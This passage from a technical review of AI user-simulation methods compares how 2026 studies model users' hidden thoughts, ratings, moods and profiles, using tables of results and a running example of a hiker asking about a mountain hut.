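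### One reply, two states

A judge that sees only the reply often can't tell which hidden state produced it. Suppose the assistant tells the hiker that the mountain hut opens in April, and she asks for a link to the hut's website. The table gives two possible explanations for her request, with invented scores.

| | She trusts the answer | She doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why she wants the link | To book a bed | To check the opening date |
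| Her message | Asks for the link | Asks for the link |
| HumanLM-style score for the state | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Her private rating of the answer (1–5) | 5 | 2 |
| Her response if the assistant adds that the path is clear | Plans her route | Asks for a source |

Both states cover the one key point in her message, that she wants the website. Both also add a motive that the message doesn't support, so the judge gives them the same penalty. A simulator that always writes the trusting state loses no reward on this turn. But if half the people who send this message have doubts, it will be wrong about how that half reacts to the next claim. An assistant trained on the simulator's ratings would also get full marks for giving an opening date that half its users didn't believe.

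*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) provides evidence that messages often hide such differences. In the study, 1,058 people worked with assistants on tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One person preparing for a trip received a standard checklist. They privately noted that it was generic and ignored their conference, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown, which a satisfied user might also have requested. Across all the conversations, the private notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the messages.

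Language models are not good at recovering these thoughts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to infer them from the conversations, and a judge scored their guesses from 1 to 5 against people's notes, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average score was 2.93 for the reasons behind messages and 2.54 for reactions to answers, even though the models also had the user's next message, if there was one, when inferring reactions.

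The same three models predicted people's next messages better when they had the private notes, with average similarity to the real message rising from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. An accurate hidden state would therefore be useful to a simulator, although even with the notes the models failed to predict most of the next message. The notes are also an imperfect record of people's thoughts, because writing down a reaction may sharpen it and people can report only the thoughts they are aware of.

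### A rating before every reply

In October 2026, Naous and colleagues trained simulators that evaluate the assistant before writing each message. The simulator records this evaluation as a hidden state with five parts: a private thought, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. A simulated user who asked for help with a browser extension might think that the assistant misunderstood the setup, rate the answer 2, and then write only "try something different".

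The training data didn't contain real users' thoughts or ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them from the WildChat logs. In one of the paper's examples, the user's supposed private thought begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", which is an observer's guess based on the user's next message.

The table compares four simulators based on Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model. The first column of results shows whether the simulators criticise the assistant at the same points as real users. The second shows how closely their text matches real users' text on ten statistics, where 1 is a perfect match. Lower perplexity is better.

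| Simulator | Timing of criticism (F-score × 100) | Match with human text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 67.1 | 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned, no state | 74.4 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuned, rating only | 76.4 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned, full state | 73.0 | 0.86 | 3.1 |

Most of the improvement over prompting came from fine-tuning. Adding the full state made the text more realistic but the timing of criticism slightly worse, because the simulator missed more occasions on which real users complained. The full state also made timing worse in a smaller and a larger model, and in the larger one it didn't make the text more realistic. Timing was best with a rating alone, so adding more parts to a state can make some behaviour less realistic.

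Naous and colleagues then compared the simulators' ratings with those of real people, using the conversations from *SimulatorArena*. They averaged each simulator's ratings over a conversation and correlated the average with the participant's rating. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40 for simulators trained with the full state and 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted ones. The difference was not statistically significant for the largest model. Because participants rated each conversation only once, this test can't show whether a simulator's rating fell after the same answer that disappointed the person. It also doesn't test the private thoughts.

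The simulator's ratings can serve as the training reward, so no separate judge is needed. An assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 41.1% for one trained on an outside judge's ratings of conversations with the same simulator. Training on the simulator's ratings took less than half as much computation.

### When the state gives away the ending

Designers sometimes label a recorded user by how the conversation ended, such as "bought the item" or "ended frustrated", and train a simulator to act in line with that label. The label depends partly on what the assistant in the recorded conversation did, as does a profile built from a finished conversation.

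*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shop where 80% of customers buy when the assistant recommends item A and 20% buy when it recommends item B. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so 50% of customers bought something. A new assistant always recommends A, so 80% should buy. But a simulator that draws the label "bought" as often as it appeared in the old logs will still produce a 50% purchase rate, so the new assistant will look no better than the old one.

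The simulator generates a new state at every turn from the conversation so far, describing the user's emotion, mental effort and current intent. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled these states in real conversations without seeing later turns, and the simulator learned to write the state and then the message. The table compares simulators trained on WildChat with real users.

| Measure | Real users | No state | Label from whole conversation | State updated each turn |
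|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.3 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Words per turn | 113 | 86 | 81 | 110 |
| Task left unresolved | 85% | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| Refining a request step by step | 48% | 32% | 29% | 30% |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |

Updating the state brought the length of conversations and messages much closer to that of real users. But in the last three rows, the simulator without any state was closer to real users than the one that updated its state. These results don't support the claim by Tennenholtz and colleagues that updating the state resolves the distortions caused by whole-conversation labels.

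The method did better with unfamiliar assistants. In a shopping test, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how much the total number of words varied between users. In conversations of six or more turns, this total varied about seven times as much among simulated users with whole-conversation labels as among real users. With updated states it varied 1.4 times as much, and when the simulator also saw the assistant's instructions, 1.07 times as much.

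A developer may still want to test an assistant on impatient users, so the simulator receives a starting mood and a profile of how easily the user loses patience. Neither depends on what the assistant does later. The table shows how many conversations with each of four unfamiliar assistants involved a frustrated user.

| Assistant | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Average patience | Low patience |
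|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Very brief matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

With the label, about three quarters of simulated users became frustrated whichever assistant they talked to, so the test could not distinguish between the assistants. With the low-patience profile, frustration depended strongly on the assistant, which is a clear gain in control. But this doesn't show that the wordy expert would frustrate 38.6% of impatient people, because the study has no separate figures for them.

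A language model inferred the emotional states in the training data from the conversation text. In the earlier *ConvApparel* study, frustration inferred from conversations correlated only weakly with the frustration shoppers reported. These simulators may therefore have learned to express frustration in the right places without their states matching what shoppers felt.

### Slow and fast states

The three methods above all train the simulator. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) only prompts a language model to keep a structured record of the user. Some entries change slowly, such as the user's values, circumstances and general attitude to the assistant. Others change quickly, such as mood, current concerns and opinions of the latest answer. The record also lists unresolved goals and the history of the user's trust.

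At each turn, the model updates the record and uses it to write the user's message. An assistant that can read the record then replies. For the hiker, the slow entries might include her love of camping and her one free weekend, and the fast ones might include her annoyance about the wrong opening date. Her trust could fall after that error and affect her next message. But the prompt contains no human data on how far trust should fall, and Wang and colleagues say the entries are "not measurements of a real user's mental state".

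These simulated users were compared with others that had the same personas but neither the record nor instructions on how to behave at each turn. A language-model judge rated topics as explored in more depth with the full method, and the advantage grew from 0.16 standard deviations over the first five turns to 1.02 over 40. This comparison can't separate the effect of the record from that of the instructions. Separately, human annotators passed 98% of 1,240 conversations for coherence, relevance, and consistency with the persona and the record, but a conversation can meet these criteria and still be unrealistic.

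The method is mainly for training assistants. A second model learns to give the same answers as the first assistant without seeing the record, so it has to work out the user's needs from the conversation. After training on these answers and on questions about the simulated users, Qwen 2.5 7B followed people's earlier preferences in 56.8% of test cases, up from 23.4%. Its score on predicting what characters in stories believe rose from 31% to 44%, but OLMo-3-7B lost 8.2 points on the same test. Invented states can therefore produce useful training data, at least for some models, even if no real person's mind changes the way the record does.

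### Learning how to describe a user

Another approach improves the description given to the simulator without changing the simulator. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write this description from a real conversation. One part describes the user's task and the other describes the user's behavior. The description is ordinary text, unlike the per-user vectors in *PRISM-X*. Because it stays fixed throughout the simulated conversation, it is a learned representation of the user rather than a changing state.

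During training, the model writes a description of the user, and two simulators use it to replay the user's part in a real conversation. Judges compare the results with the original conversation and explain what was wrong. The model revises its description using this feedback and is trained to write the revised version on its first attempt. For example, it might learn to replace "goal-oriented" with a note that the user adds requirements one at a time.

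Across 700 conversations, a judge rated the simulated users' fidelity from 1 to 10. They averaged 4.95 with UserRepGen-4B's descriptions, 3.90 with GPT-5.5's and 3.41 with those of the small model before training. However, the trained model more consistently included requirements and changes of direction from later in the conversation. This helps reproduce the original conversation, but as Tennenholtz and colleagues warn, it can also reveal how the conversation ends.

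A stricter test used 147 people from Jin and colleagues' study who had each held at least two conversations. A description of how a person behaved in one conversation helped to simulate that person on another task, and worked modestly better than a description of a stranger. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 mini had to pick which of four conversations came from the same person as a given one. It was right 51% of the time using the learned descriptions and 44% using the full conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. The descriptions therefore capture some lasting habits. These people had also recorded their private thoughts, but Mehri and colleagues evaluated the simulations only on behaviour.

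### Is a readable state worth having?

The table sorts the five methods by the kind of state they use and shows the closest each came to checking it against people.

| Method | Form of state | Prompted or trained | Closest check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentences on six dimensions | Trained | People judged the replies, not the states |
| Naous and colleagues | Rating, labels and short text | Trained | People's ratings of whole conversations |
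| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Emotion, effort and intent at each turn | Trained | Real users' behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | Record with slow and fast entries | Prompted | Annotators checked consistency |
| Mehri and colleagues | Learned description, fixed for the conversation | Separate model trained to write it | Real users' behaviour |

Only Naous and colleagues compared part of the state with what people reported about their own experience. Some purposes don't require that comparison. For example, a developer who wants to know how an assistant treats an impatient user can specify the impatience and read the state afterwards to see where the conversation went wrong.

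Reading the state is useful only if the state affects what the simulated user does. Mannekote and colleagues' study of role-playing models showed that this can't be assumed. A developer can check by changing one entry, such as a rating from 5 to 1, and seeing whether the next message changes.

Omissions from a state are harder to notice. HumanLM's instructions define a belief as a general view of how people or the world work, such as that loyalty has to be earned. They exclude beliefs about a particular event, so the hiker's discovery that snow covers the pass in May would not count. The six dimensions also leave out trust in the assistant. The rating simulator records whether the hiker liked an answer, but has no separate entry for whether it changed her mind. In Jin and colleagues' study, 13% of the reasons people gave for their messages concerned their circumstances and constraints, which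 have no obvious place among HumanLM's dimensions.

A simulator may still respond to something its state omits, because it also reads the conversation. But training doesn't reward it for getting the omitted part right, and a developer who reads only the state could conclude that the hiker had lost interest in camping.

People's private notes could help with both problems. Researchers could run these simulators on the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, have the simulator write a state before it sees each new message, and compare that state with what the person reported at that moment. Because the notes are free text, they would also show which reasons the chosen dimensions miss.
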